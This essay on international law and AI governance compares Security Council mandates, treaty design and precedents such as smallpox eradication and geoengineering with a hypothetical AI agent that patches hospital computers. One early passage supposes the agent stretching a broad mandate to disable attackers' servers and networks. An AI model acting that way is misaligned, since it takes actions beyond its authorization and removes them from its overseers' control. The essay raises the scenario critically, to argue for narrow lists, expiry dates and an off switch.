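Governments can invoke a loosely worded Security Council resolution to justify a different war years later, as happened with Resolution 678. The war it authorized in 1990 ended in weeks, but the phrase about restoring peace in the area had no end date. When Britain joined the American invasion of Iraq in March 2003, its attorney general argued that Iraq's failure to disarm had revived the 1990 authorization. Kofi Annan, then the UN Secretary-General, called the invasion illegal.

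The dispute over Libya was about the purpose of the force the Council had authorized. Muammar Gaddafi's army was approaching Benghazi when the Council voted, and air strikes by a coalition led by France, the United States and Britain stopped it. NATO took command at the end of March and kept bombing as rebels advanced, until the rebels killed Gaddafi in October. American, British and French leaders argued that civilians would not be safe while he ruled. Russia, China and others replied that the Council had authorized states to protect civilians, not to change the government. A British House of Commons committee concluded in 2016 that a limited intervention to protect civilians had drifted into regime change. That seems right. One consequence came in October 2011, when Russia cited Libya in vetoing a resolution on Syria.

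An AI agent could make the same move much faster. If it were told to take all necessary measures to protect hospitals, it might reason that it must disable the attackers' servers, and then the network those servers depend on. A stated purpose is useful for interpreting a list of permitted repairs, but using it in place of the list is dangerous.

In Resolution 1540, the Council declared the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons a threat to peace and told all states to change their laws. It wasn't responding to a particular crisis, and the resolution looks a lot like legislation. A committee reviews what states have done, and its mandate now runs to 2032. Several governments dislike this use of the Council. Security Council Report recounts that in a 2024 debate on cyber threats, Egypt warned against using the Council as a legislature on matters that need wider negotiation. In 2025,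 though, Morocco suggested a similar approach to AI in the hands of terrorists and other private groups.

Resolution 2177 had the broadest support of the five, with about 130 states sponsoring it. The Council found that the Ebola outbreak in West Africa was a threat to international peace and security, but such a finding doesn't by itself compel anyone to act. The resolution didn't invoke Chapter VII and mostly urged states to help. Aid workers and foreign soldiers went to the region with the consent of its governments. The call to lift travel restrictions had less effect. Australia, which had voted for the resolution, stopped processing visas for people from the affected countries about a month later.

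### A mandate for a body that didn't exist yet

Resolution 2803 is the closest of the five to what an AI mandate might look like, because the Council gave broad powers to a new body it doesn't run. It authorized the Board of Peace to set up "operational entities" in Gaza and, with participating states, to deploy a stabilization force, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Authorizes International Stabilization Force in Gaza, Adopting Resolution 2803 (2025)* (2025). China complained that the text was vague about the Board's structure, composition and terms of reference, and Slovenia asked for clear ones, but China abstained and Slovenia voted yes. Panama's delegate said the suffering in Gaza demanded an urgent response and warned against rejecting a good measure because it was imperfect.

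ASIL's *The Security Council as Architect* points out that the resolution contains no criteria for appointing the Board, no guarantee of Palestinian representation and no mechanism for UN oversight. JURIST's *A Veto You Can't See* (2026) says that Trump chairs the Board personally, not on behalf of the US government, and for an indefinite term. It asks whether the Council can give Chapter VII authority to a body that it didn't create, doesn't staff and can't review.

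Lawyers disagree about whether the Council used Chapter VII in Resolution 2803. The Nation (2025) objected that the resolution never mentions it. Chatham House's *What is Security Council Resolution 2803, and what does it mean* (2025) calls the wording a compromise that avoids settling the issue. The resolution finds a threat to "regional" peace instead of the usual "international" peace, which Chatham House thinks just about qualifies, and the phrase "all necessary measures" clearly points towards Chapter VII. Chatham House has the better argument, since no rule requires the Council to name the chapter. Still, an operator in the field shouldn't have to guess whether it may act without consent.

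The reporting rule would be an even bigger problem for an AI system. A report every six months may be enough for building a police force, but the repair agent could change millions of machines in that time. The Council would learn of a mistake long after the agent had repeated it across those machines.

### The reverse veto

A permanent member can use its veto to stop the Security Council from ending a mandate, as well as to block new action. A mandate with no end date continues until the Council passes another resolution to end it, and any permanent member can veto that resolution. The lawyer David Caron named this the reverse veto in 1993.

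The Security Council's trade ban on Iraq had no end date, so lifting it required a new resolution, which any permanent member could veto even if the other fourteen Council members supported it. By the late 1990s, Russia, China and France wanted to relax or lift the ban because ordinary Iraqis were suffering badly. The United States and Britain refused, so it stayed in place until May 2003, after the invasion.

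An end date creates the opposite problem, because one permanent member can end a mandate by vetoing its renewal. In early 1999, UN peacekeepers in Macedonia were helping to keep the wars in the region from spreading. Their mandate was about to expire when Macedonia established relations with Taiwan. China vetoed the extension, and the mission closed. China denied that Taiwan was the reason, but few other governments believed the denial.

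Resolution 2803 has both problems. The United States can veto any attempt to end the Board's mandate before December 31, 2027, and any permanent member can veto a renewal beyond that date.

In 2015 the Council used the reverse veto as a safeguard. It lifted sanctions on Iran under a nuclear agreement, but any state in the agreement could complain that Iran was in serious breach. The sanctions would then return after thirty days unless the Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted, which any permanent member could veto. Britain, France and Germany triggered the procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned in September, although Russia and China dispute that their return was lawful.

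The Council could apply this idea to an off switch in the repair agent's mandate. For example, if any three members objected, the agent would have to stop within the hour and could restart only after a new vote. Requiring three members would keep one hostile government from switching it off during an attack. The mandate should also expire after a few months. A permanent member might then block its renewal, but for this agent, losing the mandate is safer than keeping it too long, because countries that still wanted the agent could invite it.

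### When the Council says no

In December 2021, Ireland and Niger asked the Security Council to treat climate change as a factor in conflicts. Their draft resolution would have asked the UN to consider climate risks in its work on preventing conflict and the Secretary-General to write a report, but it would not have ordered any state to cut emissions. The draft had 113 sponsors and got twelve votes in favor, but Russia vetoed it. China abstained, and India voted against it, arguing that climate policy belongs in the UNFCCC, where every country takes part.

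Kosovo is the best-known case of states acting without the Council's permission. In 1998 the Council found that the conflict between Yugoslav forces and Kosovo's Albanians threatened peace in the region, and made demands under Chapter VII. It did not authorize force, and Russia and China were expected to veto any attempt to do so. NATO bombed Yugoslavia anyway, for 78 days from March 1999. Two days into the campaign, the Council rejected a Russian resolution demanding that NATO stop, by twelve votes to three. That vote did not make the bombing lawful, and the United States, Britain and France could have vetoed the resolution if it had won a majority.

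An independent commission led by the South African judge Richard Goldstone and the Swedish politician Carl Tham concluded in 2000 that the campaign was "illegal but legitimate". It was illegal because the Council hadn't approved it, but the commission considered it legitimate because diplomatic options had run out and the campaign freed most of Kosovo's people from a long period of oppression.

Critics dispute both parts of that verdict. More than 800,000 Albanians fled or were driven out of Kosovo, mostly after the bombing began, and Human Rights Watch estimated that the bombs killed about 500 civilians. The commission's defenders answer that Yugoslav forces carried out the expulsions and had started them before the bombing. Other critics worry more about the precedent, because if a good enough cause excuses breaking the rule, each government will judge its own cause. In 2000, a group of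 more than 130 developing countries rejected any right of humanitarian intervention.

"Legitimate" here means morally justified, which is narrower than Buchanan and Keohane's sense of having the right to rule. NATO may have been morally justified in bombing without having the right to make such decisions for other countries. A company that ran the repair agent without permission during a wave of hospital attacks could claim the same justification. The claim might even be valid once, but it wouldn't give the company a mandate to run the agent during the next wave.

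Another reverse veto followed the bombing. In June 1999 the Council authorized a NATO-led force and a UN administration in Kosovo for twelve months, "to continue thereafter unless the Security Council decides otherwise". Kosovo declared independence in 2008, but both missions were still there 25 years after the resolution.

### The Council's own record on AI

The Council held its first formal meeting on AI in July 2023, at Britain's invitation, and a second in December 2024, at the invitation of the United States, according to Security Council Report's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). South Korea organized the first open debate on the subject in September 2025. *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that the American delegate, Michael Kratsios, rejected all attempts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI" at that debate.

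Despite these meetings, by March 2026 the Council had adopted only one document specifically about technology, a presidential statement of October 2024 on scientific developments. A presidential statement needs the agreement of all fifteen members and doesn't authorize anything. Early drafts mentioned expert advice and reporting on new technology in particular conflicts, but those parts were removed during negotiations, according to Security Council Report. At the end of 2025, Slovenia, France, Denmark and Greece issued their own statement on AI. The Stimson Center noted that it avoided taking a position on who should govern the technology.

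Meetings became more frequent in late 2026. On September 2, the Council held an informal dialogue on using AI to prevent and resolve conflicts. An informal expert group on technology first met on November 18, according to Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026), and the Council held another open debate six days later. The expert group can inform members before they negotiate, but it doesn't speak for the Council.

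*The United Nations Security Council in the Age of AI Conflict*, a 2026 study from the NYU Center on International Cooperation, identifies five gaps in the Council's work. Among them, the Council lacks regular access to technical experts, doesn't consistently consider AI when it discusses particular countries, struggles to establish who is responsible for harm that AI helped to cause, and has been slow to use AI in its own work. The new expert group should help with access to experts.

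The Council hasn't worked out when something involving AI would count as a threat to the peace under Article 39, and this remaining gap matters most for authorization. States haven't pressed it to do so. Albania blamed Iran for a cyberattack on its government in 2022 and cut off diplomatic relations, and Georgia complained of a large attack in 2020. Few letters to the Council about such attacks invoke Article 39, and none of the main examples that Security Council Report examined described the incident as a use of force. Governments may well be cautious because they run their own cyber operations.

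The NYU study predicts that permanent members will resist limits on the military AI they are developing, but that there will be less resistance to using AI in conflict prevention and peacekeeping. Small peacekeeping projects are already under way. The UN mission in Cyprus is building an AI agent to search its records, and the mission in the Central African Republic is developing one to help with analysis. A study for the UN's peacekeeping department described a more ambitious possibility, "digital blue helmets" who would protect computer networks and perhaps disrupt attackers. Some governments doubted that this was feasible. China has insisted that missions consult the host country before using surveillance technology. Patching hospital computers with the host's consent would be a small step from current projects, and much easier than entering those computers against the host's will.

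### Forty scientists and an annual meeting

The UN also has two bodies devoted to AI, which the General Assembly set up in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve three-year terms as individuals rather than as government delegates. Its annual report on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI is meant to inform policy without prescribing it. The panel presents the report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting that alternates between Geneva and New York.

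Neither body can bind a state, give orders to a company or authorize an AI system to act. Their remit covers only civilian uses, so the panel could assess software that patches hospital computers but not software that shuts down an enemy's air defences. That boundary will be hard to draw when the attackers are military hackers.

They could still help whoever decides. The panel could assess whether a repair agent reliably stays within its list, and states could use the Dialogue to discuss common tests. In November 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres told the Council that the panel gives all countries the same evidence and called for a multilateral framework for managing AI risks with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

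However, a vote protects less against error when every government relies on the same report. The panel could reduce that risk by publishing its members' disagreements as well as their shared conclusions.

### Could the Council send in the repair agent?

If criminals used one security hole to shut down hospitals in thirty countries and patients were dying, the Security Council could reasonably call this a threat to international peace and security, as it did with Ebola. The United Nations Charter's rule against intervening in domestic matters would not prevent enforcement under Chapter VII, because the rule makes an exception for it.

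Article 41 looks like the right basis for the repairs. Its examples include interrupting "telegraphic, radio, and other means of communication", and closing a security hole is milder than that. The list isn't exhaustive. In 1993 the Council created the Yugoslavia tribunal under Chapter VII, and the tribunal later held that Article 41 covered its creation, although the article doesn't mention courts. Article 42 would be harder to use, because it refers to "air, sea, or land forces". According to Security Council Report, some lawyers read it broadly enough to include cyber operations, but this would matter only if the agent did something comparable to an armed attack, such as destroying the criminals' equipment.

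The best resolution would probably start by requiring every state to close the security hole within three days, using its own technicians or the agent, much as Resolution 1540 starts by imposing duties on states. If a hospital's system still had the hole after that, the agent could fix it without the government's consent. The mandate would list the permitted repairs, expire after ninety days and include the off switch described earlier.

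A Council resolution would also have to be explicit about privacy. In *Al-Jedda* (2011), British forces had held a man without trial in Iraq, and Britain argued before the European Court of Human Rights that a Council resolution had required this. The court presumed that the Council doesn't mean to make states violate human rights unless it clearly says so, and ruled against Britain. A European state that ran the repair agent therefore couldn't rely on a vague phrase like "all necessary measures" to justify reading patients' files.

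A treaty is better suited to authorizing routine software patching than a Security Council resolution. The Council can act against future dangers, as it did in Resolution 1540, but treating every outdated computer in the world as a threat to the peace would badly stretch Article 39 of the UN Charter.

Political agreement would be harder to get than legal authority. When the Council discussed ransomware attacks on hospitals in November 2024, China called the subject highly specialized and technical and suggested discussing it elsewhere. Russia wants the General Assembly to remain the main forum for cyber threats. No permanent member had an interest in protecting the Ebola virus, but some hackers work for governments or with their tolerance. A resolution might pass if an attack hit all five permanent members at once, or if those that disliked the resolution abstained. Otherwise, states that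 wanted the agent would need to sign a treaty or each invite it separately.

### Could it authorize the cooling programme?

The cooling programme fits Chapter VII much less well. Nothing in Article 39 clearly forbids the Council from finding that drought and famine in a hotter world threaten peace, but it couldn't pass even the mild climate resolution of 2021. Nine votes would be enough to approve the flights, which would change the weather of all 193 UN members. Nine of fifteen is 60%, well short of the three quarters that Weitzman proposed for raising the dose, and it is doubtful that those nine governments could speak for everyone else.

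The reverse veto would also be far more dangerous here than for the repair agent. If the mandate had no end date, one permanent member that liked the cooler weather could keep the aircraft flying against the wishes of the rest of the Council. A fixed end date would let one permanent member end the programme abruptly after decades, and the warming it had offset would return quickly. The mandate would instead need to reduce the dose slowly each year unless the Council voted to maintain it. Even then, the permanent members would have a power over the programme that no other country had.

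The Council is better suited to stopping a cooling programme than to starting one. If a medium-sized country began spraying particles by itself and its neighbours threatened to shoot down the aircraft, the threat to peace would be obvious. The Council could order the country to wind the programme down and impose sanctions if it refused. It could not do that to a permanent member, or to a country that a permanent member chose to protect.

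## Has the world ever approved a deliberate planet-wide intervention?

The closest the world has come is the eradication of smallpox. Governments agreed through the World Health Organization (WHO) to eradicate the virus worldwide, and they succeeded. But each government still decided whether vaccinators could enter its territory, whereas none could keep particles released to cool the planet out of its sky. States have also negotiated over fertilizing the ocean, reflecting sunlight, and releasing genes built to spread through wild animals, mostly to restrict such projects. They couldn't agree even to commission a report on reflecting sunlight.

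### Two votes on smallpox

Smallpox killed around three in ten people who caught its more severe form. A vaccine had existed since 1796, but in 1955 the World Health Assembly, where each WHO member has one vote, rejected eradication as unrealistic. Viktor Zhdanov, a Soviet deputy health minister, proposed it again in 1958. *Development of the Global Smallpox Eradication Programme, 1958-1966* recounts his argument that countries free of smallpox were paying to vaccinate everyone repeatedly because travellers could bring the virus back.

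In 1959 the World Health Assembly voted unanimously for worldwide smallpox eradication. It recommended that countries with smallpox run their own programmes, and told WHO to offer them advice. The resolution gave nobody the right to enter a country or vaccinate anyone, and it came with very little money. WHO estimated that vaccinating the 977 million people in infected areas, at ten cents each, would cost about $98 million, but its planned smallpox budget for 1960 was about $191,000.

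Six years after that pledge, WHO's headquarters still had only one doctor and a secretary working on smallpox. In 1966 the Director-General asked for $2.4 million for smallpox for the following year, as part of a total WHO budget that needed a two-thirds majority. Several rich countries wanted WHO to grow more slowly. The Assembly voted down a smaller French budget and then an American compromise before passing the full budget by 60 votes to 26, two more than it needed. No WHO budget had ever passed so narrowly.

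The sums were small compared with what governments could save. The American share of the extra money was about $800,000, while the United States believed it was spending $20 million a year on routine smallpox vaccination. Later studies put that annual spending at almost $150 million. Eradication would let every country stop paying for routine smallpox vaccination, so even a government acting only in its own interest had a reason to support it.

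Countries separately gave WHO permission to work within their borders. India, for example, signed an agreement with WHO in September 1970, according to Live History India's *India's War on Smallpox*. The People's Republic of China, with more than a fifth of the world's people, had no seat in WHO when the Assembly voted. It eliminated smallpox on its own and confirmed this only in 1973.

The 1959 plan assumed that vaccinating 80% of a population would end smallpox there. Health workers later concentrated on finding each outbreak, isolating the patients and vaccinating the people around them. WHO began doing this across India in June 1973. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977, and the World Health Assembly celebrated the disease's eradication in May 1980.

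### Force at the end of the campaign

Some people in South Asia never agreed to the smallpox vaccinations their governments had approved. Between 1973 and 1975, American doctors working under WHO intimidated local health officials and sometimes used coercion. In Bihar in 1975, health officials went to a tribal family's house with police, according to Nepali Times' *How Nepal eradicated the smallpox virus*, which draws on the historian Paul Greenough. The historian Randall Packard describes a tendency among aid workers to feel entitled to do whatever the mission required, regardless of local law.

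Forced vaccination wasn't common, even in South Asia. It helped contain outbreaks, but it also caused resentment that may have made later vaccination campaigns harder. The pressure to use it grew as success came closer, because each remaining refusal mattered more when a single missed case could start another outbreak. The repair agent could face the same pressure if its mandate set a target of zero vulnerable hospitals. The Assembly's resolutions didn't cover what vaccinators should do when someone refused, and an AI mandate would need to cover refusals.

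### Iron in the ocean

Adding iron to some parts of the ocean makes plankton grow, and part of the carbon they absorb sinks when they die. Anyone with a ship can try it. In 2012 a private company dumped about 100 tonnes of iron sulphate off western Canada, hoping to revive salmon stocks and sell carbon credits.

The London Protocol of 1996, which regulates dumping at sea, is the main treaty concerned. In 2008 its parties declared that ocean fertilization should be allowed only for legitimate research, but that resolution wasn't binding. In October 2013 they adopted an amendment to make this restriction binding.

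The amendment's list of controlled activities, Annex 4, so far contains only ocean fertilization. Parties may permit a listed activity only if the list says so, and they may permit fertilization only for research. A government that receives an application must first assess the risks under Annex 5. If it grants a permit, the operator must monitor and report the effects and prepare for problems, according to *Marine geoengineering*, a page from the IMO, the UN's shipping agency. The amendment's ban applies only to listed techniques, according to the clause quoted in Columbia Law School's *International Governance of mCDR* (2025), on removing carbon dioxide with the sea. The IMO page is therefore wrong to describe Annex 4 as a list of methods "proven safe".

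An amendment like this takes effect only after two thirds of the parties accept it, and it binds only those that do. The University of Oregon's *Amendment to Article 6 of the Protocol* describes the same rule for an earlier amendment. The Protocol has roughly 55 parties, so about 37 must accept. Nine had done so by 2025, according to IMO, and the amendment is almost certainly still not in force. The parties drew up a plan that year to speed up ratification. Ratification has probably been slow partly because few governments expect to license ocean fertilization, and those that oppose it can already cite the 2008 resolution.

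Even if the amendment took effect, a single government would decide on each permit. An operator refused by one country could apply to a more lenient one, although every party would have to follow the same rules. The parties also could not approve fertilization on a scale that might affect the climate without changing the list. They could do that fairly quickly, because under the Protocol two thirds of the parties voting can change such an annex, and the change binds each party after 100 days unless that party objects.

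### A failed request for a report on sunlight

No treaty deals specifically with reflecting sunlight to cool the planet, usually called solar geoengineering or solar radiation modification. A 1976 convention bans hostile changes to the environment. Its terms don't hinder peaceful changes, but they don't settle whether those changes are lawful. In 2010 the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity asked governments to prevent climate geoengineering that might harm biodiversity, except for small studies, until the science was adequate. That request isn't binding, and the United States has never joined the convention.

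Switzerland has twice asked the UN Environment Assembly, where all UN members sit, to have experts assess the technology. It withdrew the first proposal in 2019, after the United States and Saudi Arabia opposed it. In February 2024, Switzerland and Monaco proposed an expert group to report on possible uses, risks and ethics. They withdrew that proposal too, Dawn reported.

Many more countries took part the second time. McLaren and Corry write in *Countries failed to agree first steps on solar geoengineering at the UN* that most of those from Africa and Latin America wanted something very different from what the United States wanted. African environment ministers had called in 2023 for a "global governance mechanism for non-use", and the African states wanted the resolution to recognize that call. Alia Hassan, who works on international policy for a group that promotes discussion of solar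 geoengineering, writes that their main concern was moral hazard, the risk that a promise of cheap cooling would weaken efforts to cut emissions.

In July 2025, the African ministers again rejected any attempt to promote solar geoengineering as a climate solution. They also asked for a UN General Assembly resolution, according to ETC Group (2025), which campaigns against the technology. *UNEA-7 and the Quiet Conversation on SRM* (Hassan and Thompson, 2025) reports that nobody proposed a resolution when the Environment Assembly met again that December.

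Research has continued without an agreement. UNEP's *Solar Radiation Modification* reports that funding rose from about $35 million in 2010–2014 to more than $110 million in 2020–2024. In May 2026 an Indian government think tank set up a working group on the risks and possible rules, according to the newsletter *Monthly Solar Geoengineering Updates (May'2026)*. More than 250 people met in Reykjavik in October to discuss intervening in the climate. Heatmap News' *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026) found them deeply divided over money, governance and deployment.

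Some companies haven't waited for international approval. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Solar Radiation Modification (SRM) Primer*, the American start-up Make Sunsets had released balloons carrying a total of about a tenth of a ton of sulphur dioxide by April 2025. Cooling the planet noticeably would take millions of tonnes a year, so the balloons have no measurable effect, but nobody outside the company authorized them. Stardust, a better-funded American-Israeli company, published its own voluntary code of conduct in April 2026.

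### Is more research the cautious choice?

A UNEP working paper of May 2026 concluded that solar geoengineering is not currently a viable response to climate change, but that further research under global oversight would be prudent. A group led by the lawyer Margaretha Wewerinke-Singh disagreed in November. Precaution normally restrains an activity until there is evidence that its risks are acceptable. The group argues that nobody can gather that evidence safely for solar geoengineering, because only full deployment would show its effect on the climate. According to the University of Amsterdam's *Precaution means non-use* (2026), they conclude that states should commit not to develop it, test it outdoors or use it.

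They are right that a small trial couldn't settle the main question, and even a large one would take a long time to do so. Half a degree of cooling would show in the global temperature almost at once, but a change in rainfall is much harder to detect. Suppose a region's yearly rainfall typically varies by 15% around a well-known average, and the programme reduces it by 5%. The uncertainty in an average of n years is about 15/√n percent. For anyone to be reasonably confident of the change, that uncertainty has to fall to about half the change's size, or 2.5%, which takes 36 years. Climate models could help sooner, but for some regions their results differ even on whether rainfall would rise or fall, according to Lazard (2026), in *Planetary Power*, a collection from the Carnegie Endowment.

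The argument is weaker against tiny outdoor experiments. Releasing a kilogram of particles to see how they clump together doesn't pose a planetary risk. The serious objection is that it makes the next step easier, and people have stopped experiments for that reason. In 2021 Harvard researchers called off a balloon flight in northern Sweden after objections from the Saami Council, which represents Indigenous people there, even though the flight would have released nothing. Non-use is also risky if warming turns out to be much worse than expected. Wewerinke-Singh replies that hiding the warming would make it easier to keep emitting.

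### Consent to a gene that spreads

Engineered gene drives could also cross borders without anyone's permission. A gene drive is a piece of DNA that nearly all of an animal's offspring inherit, instead of the usual half. Researchers hope to use one against the mosquitoes that carry malaria, which kills around 600,000 people a year, mostly in Africa.

In the ideal case, a mosquito passes on the ordinary gene only if it inherited that gene from both parents. If the ordinary gene's share of the copies is q in one generation, it is therefore q² in the next. A share of 99% falls to about 53% after six generations and below 1% after nine, which may take less than a year. Real gene drives would spread more slowly, because mosquitoes have to travel and some would develop resistance.

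In November 2018 the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity rejected a moratorium, which several African governments had opposed because of malaria. They called on governments to consider a release only after assessing its risks and putting measures in place to limit harm. The decision also calls for consent from Indigenous peoples and local communities who might be affected, but only "where appropriate" and "in accordance with national circumstances and legislation". Because consent need only be "sought or obtained", a government could ask a village for consent, be refused and still release the mosquitoes without violating that wording.

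Nobody appears to have released a gene drive into the wild, but a simpler project shows why withdrawing consent might not stop one. In 2019 the research group Target Malaria released sterile modified mosquitoes, without a gene drive, in the village of Bana in Burkina Faso, with the community's agreement. The government suspended the group's work in August 2025. The suspension could take effect because sterile mosquitoes die out within weeks, whereas a working gene drive might already have spread too far to stop.

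### What carries over to the cooling programme

| Case | Who decided | Could a state avoid the effects? | Could anyone undo it? | When did approval come? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallpox | The Assembly set the goal; each government let vaccinators in | It could refuse vaccination, but eradication removed the threat for everyone | Vaccination could stop; bringing back the virus would be a disaster | Long after the vaccine existed |
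| Ocean fertilization | Parties adopted the rules; each government would issue permits for research | Not if fertilization were large enough | Adding iron could stop, but damage to sea life might last | After early trials, and only for research |
| Solar geoengineering | No international body | No | Stopping would bring the warming back | It hasn't come, though small releases have begun |
| Gene drives | Parties set loose conditions; governments decide on releases | Not if the animals crossed its border | Probably not | Conditions came before any release in the wild |

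Smallpox eradication is only a partial precedent for the cooling programme. Governments disagreed about cost and feasibility, but none wanted to keep the disease. They would disagree about the right temperature even if the cooling were free, as Weitzman's voting model assumes. A health ministry could also try vaccination in one district and change its method if it failed, but a cooling programme can't be tried in one district first.

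The 1966 budget would have failed if three supporters had voted no, and smallpox would have kept spreading while WHO looked for money. A cooling programme that lost a budget vote in its twentieth year might have to stop abruptly, so before the first flight, states should set aside the money for a slow wind-down.

They should also agree to compensate people without waiting for proof that the programme caused their losses. If it takes 36 years to show that a region has lost 5% of its rain, a farmer who must prove the programme was responsible won't be paid in time. A fund could instead pay whenever rainfall fell below an agreed level, much as the UN's emergency fund paid in Bangladesh when the river was about to rise above a set level. The fund would sometimes pay for droughts the programme hadn't caused, but that seems fair because people couldn't opt out of the programme.

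The London Protocol's slow amendment is one more reason to let states change dose limits without a new round of ratifications. But the right to object to an annex change makes sense for a rule that each party applies to its own ships, and it would not protect a state from a higher dose.

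## What happens when an important state refuses?

A government can refuse to join the treaty behind the cooling programme, but the air over its territory will cool anyway. Refusing the repair agent has more effect, because the agent needs permission to enter a country's computers. In both cases, the other states have to work out whether they can do the job without the state that refused, and how much pressure they may put on it.

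### What a treaty can do to outsiders

A treaty creates no duties or rights for a state that has not joined it unless that state consents (Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, quoted in Helfer's *Nonconsensual International Lawmaking*, 2007). Article 35 requires the state to accept any duty expressly and in writing. A treaty's rule can also bind states outside the treaty by becoming customary law, if states generally follow it and regard it as law. Even then, a state that has objected openly since the rule began to form is usually exempt.

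Suppose 150 states have ratified both the repair treaty and the cooling treaty, and India has ratified neither. If the repair agent works only in those 150 countries, India's refusal has no legal effect on it. By withholding consent, India avoids the treaty's duties, but the treaty may still affect it, since attackers who can no longer break into hospitals in Nairobi may try Mumbai instead. Guzman (2012), in *Against Consent*, gives the example of OPEC, the oil exporters' cartel, whose members agreed to practices that leave most other countries worse off.

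The cooling aircraft would need India's permission to enter its airspace, but they could fly over the high seas, where every state has freedom of overflight, and the winds would carry the particles to India. If India then lost part of its rain, the treaty would not be a defence. States have a customary duty to take care that activities under their control don't seriously harm other countries, and 150 governments can't waive a duty that they owe to India. But India would have to prove the harm, which could take decades for a change in rainfall.

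Until it could, the states flying the aircraft would have the stronger bargaining position. Guzman points out that states may do as they wish unless a rule of international law forbids it. Without a treaty or customary rule against it, an upriver state can keep polluting until its neighbour bribes or shames it into stopping. That freedom would help India too, since the treaty couldn't forbid it to start its own flights.

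The repair treaty would give the agent no right to enter a computer in India. Governments disagree about whether every such entry is unlawful. France treats unauthorized intrusions by another state as violations of its sovereignty, while Britain's attorney general argued in 2018 that international law had no separate sovereignty rule for cyber operations. Even on the British view, the treaty would not let its parties do anything in Indian networks that they couldn't do before they signed.

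An emergency might excuse a single repair. The International Law Commission's 2001 articles let a state plead necessity if breaking a rule is the only way to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent danger. The act must not seriously harm an essential interest of the other state. Fixing a security flaw on one Indian server during an attack on Kenyan hospitals might qualify, but routine patching wouldn't.

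### Why only four states might join

A country that joins a treaty can later leave or ignore it. An injured state can go to the International Court of Justice, but nobody can force the offender to appear or accept a penalty, as the FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, notes in a discussion of game theory. Agreements between states therefore have to be self-enforcing, meaning each member must do better by staying than by leaving.

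In *A Theory of International Cooperation* (1998), the economist Scott Barrett modeled cooperation between countries as a prisoner's dilemma with many players. Each country does best by not contributing, whatever the others do, although all would be better off if everyone contributed. Barrett proved that only a "small" number of countries can sustain full cooperation through a self-enforcing agreement.

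Suppose each of 190 states could pay for a team of AI agents that finds security holes in free software and publishes the fixes. In this example, which uses invented numbers, each team is worth 1 point to every state and costs the state that pays for it 3.5 points. A state acting alone would lose 2.5 points, so no state starts. If all 190 paid, each would gain 186.5 points.

Now suppose some states form a coalition and do whatever is best for its members as a group. With three members, each team uses up 3.5 points and brings the coalition only 3, so they don't provide any. With four members, each team brings the coalition 4 points, so they all provide teams.

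| States in the coalition | Each member gets | Each outsider gets | A member that leaves gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 (no teams) | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 4 | 0, because the other three stop paying |
| 5 | 1.5 | 5 | 4, because the other four keep paying |
| 190 | 186.5 | no outsiders | 189, because the other 189 keep paying |

Only the coalition of four is stable. If one member left, the other three would stop contributing, and the state that left would lose its half point. A fifth state has no reason to join, because it gets 4 points outside and would get only 1.5 inside. *Self-enforcing regional vaccination agreements*, which applies the same theory to infectious disease, describes this as a carrot and a stick. Members reward a newcomer by doing more and punish a departure by doing less, although doing less also hurts them. In a coalition of five or more, the punishment is too weak to keep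 members from leaving.

The four teams produce only about 2% of the benefit that 190 would. The number four depends on the cost of a team, and Barrett found that for some problems three countries are too many, while for others even 200 count as "small". If a team cost 189.5 points, for example, an agreement among all 190 states would be stable, because one departure would make the effort a loss for the rest. But each state would gain only half a point. In this model, a very large agreement is stable only when it achieves little.

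Real treaties often have far more than four members, so the model leaves something out. It treats all states as identical and ignores reputation, domestic politics and side payments. *Self-Enforcing Environmental Agreements and International Trade* reports that stable agreements in the basic emissions model have at most three signatories, but may have many more when the model includes trade in fuel and goods. A larger agreement is better only if it cuts emissions more. Many signatures on an AI treaty might similarly mean that it requires very little of its members.

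### Making it expensive to stay out

The parties can improve these odds by penalizing outsiders. Suppose each party to the software agreement stops buying certain goods from every non-party, and an outsider loses 0.05 points from each boycott. Without the boycotts, joining would leave a state 2.5 points worse off, because it gives up 3.5 points and gets 1 back from its own team. Once there are more than 50 parties, an outsider loses more than 2.5 points to boycotts, so the remaining states join. With all 190 states in, a state that left would save 2.5 points but lose 9.45 to boycotts.

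With fewer than 50 parties, the boycotts are too weak and the agreement shrinks back towards four members. The treaty could avoid this by taking effect only after, say, 60 ratifications. No state would then have to pay for a team or boycott anyone until the threat of a boycott was strong enough.

*Earth stewardship*, a paper on environmental policy, draws on Barrett to describe how a prisoner's dilemma can become a coordination problem, in which each country prefers to do its part as long as most others do. It gives as an example the Montreal Protocol's threat to restrict trade with non-parties. It also discusses the economist William Nordhaus's proposal for a climate club, whose members would give one another trade benefits that outsiders don't get.

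These calculations assume that a boycott costs its members nothing and hurts every outsider equally. Neither assumption holds if the outsider is the United States or China. If forty small economies stopped trading with either country, they would hurt themselves far more than they hurt it. Trade penalties therefore work best on medium-sized holdouts, after the largest economies have joined.

The choice of penalty also matters. Refusing to patch hospital computers in a state that stays out would be self-defeating, because attackers could use those computers to reach everyone else.

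### When one state is enough, and when one can spoil it

Some problems don't need many contributors. In his 2007 book *Why Cooperate?*, Barrett separated problems that a single best effort can solve from those in which the weakest effort decides the result. One country could deflect an asteroid for everybody. The methane detector is similar, because one good satellite system can watch the whole planet. If the United States refused to pay for it, Europe or Japan could. The cooling programme also needs only one willing actor, which is dangerous because the most eager country can act before the others agree.

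A disease can be eradicated only if every country stops it. In 2003 several states in northern Nigeria suspended polio vaccination because of rumours that the vaccine caused infertility. Polio spread from there to about twenty countries, some of which had been free of it for years. Nigeria's national government supported vaccination, so signing a treaty would not have prevented this. The repair agent would face the same difficulty with a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another. If one large country kept the agent out and didn't patch its machines, the worm could keep coming back from there.

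It helps to find out why the state refused. A government that fears espionage might accept the patch if its own technicians could inspect and install it, but that offer wouldn't persuade a government that shelters the attackers.

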